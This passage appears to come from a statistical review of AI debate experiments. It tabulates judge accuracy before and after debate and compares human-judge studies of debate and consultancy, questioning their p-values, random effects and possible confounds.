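| Judge model | Before debate | After debate | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 84.9% | 90.4% | +5.6 points |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% | +3.0 points |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% | 91.3% | −0.5 points |
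| GPT-4o | 86.4% | 84.9% | −1.5 points |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 79.0% | −6.3 points |

The average change is almost exactly zero. If we treat the five models as a sample of possible judges, the 95% interval for the average runs from about −5.6 to 5.7 points. We also treat the models as independent, although two come from OpenAI and two from Google.

The improvement for GPT-5.2 has p = 0.044, but this too may overstate the evidence. Each debate appeared twice, with the order of the arguments swapped. The researchers used cluster-level tests for groups of judges, but for single judges they used ordinary McNemar tests, which treat the two orders as independent. If GPT-5.2 always gave the same answer in both orders, there would be only half as many independent judgments, and the p-value would be about 0.15. The correct p-value is between 0.044 and 0.15, depending on how often the order changed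 the answer.

### The studies side by side

The table summarizes the experiments with human judges. For mixed models it lists the random effects, and for other analyses it names the method.

| Study | Judges and questions | Who judged what | Random effects or method | Main result | What could change it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michael and colleagues | At most 19 judges, several questions per story | Many debates first, consultancies later | Judge intercepts and slopes | 84% in debate, 74% in consultancy, p = 0.0487 in the mixed model | Stories, debaters, practice |
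| Khan and colleagues | 21 judges, 47 questions | Each judge under both protocols, no question twice | Plots by judge and by question | 88% in debate, 78% in consultancy | Judge slopes, question slopes |
| Rahman and colleagues | 68 judges, 121 claims | All in consultancy, then 51 selected judges in debate | Judge intercepts | 70.1% in debate, 60.0% in consultancy, p < 0.01 (no test named) | Selection and practice, more than claims or slopes |
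| Recchia and colleagues, two-sided arguments | 192 judges, 192 questions | Four questions each, different people in each group | Judge and question intercepts planned, but the accuracy models failed to converge | 73% with arguments, 69% without, no significant benefit | More data |
| Recchia and colleagues, research guidance | 106 judges, 48 questions each | Different people in each group | Judge, topic and question intercepts | Smaller improvement with guidance, p = 0.010 | Judge slopes: a t-test on the same contrast gives p = 0.09 |
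| Jain and colleagues, assistance | About 72 judges per condition, 280 difficult sentences | Different people in each condition | Logistic mixed model | 73.3% with evidence, 69.3% without, p = 0.023 | Rater differences, nine comparisons |
| Jain and colleagues, human-AI combination | 475 unassisted and 264 assisted raters, 1,918 sentences | Unassisted raters first, assisted raters later | Sentence and label source | 91.3% with evidence, 89.3% without, p = 0.001 | Practice between rounds |
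| Carro and colleagues | 507 judges in five conditions, 100 subtopics in ten topics | One session each | McNemar's test, with clustering by room for group discussions | 41.3% before debate, 57.6% after, p = 0.028 | Topics, and a direct comparison with consultancy |
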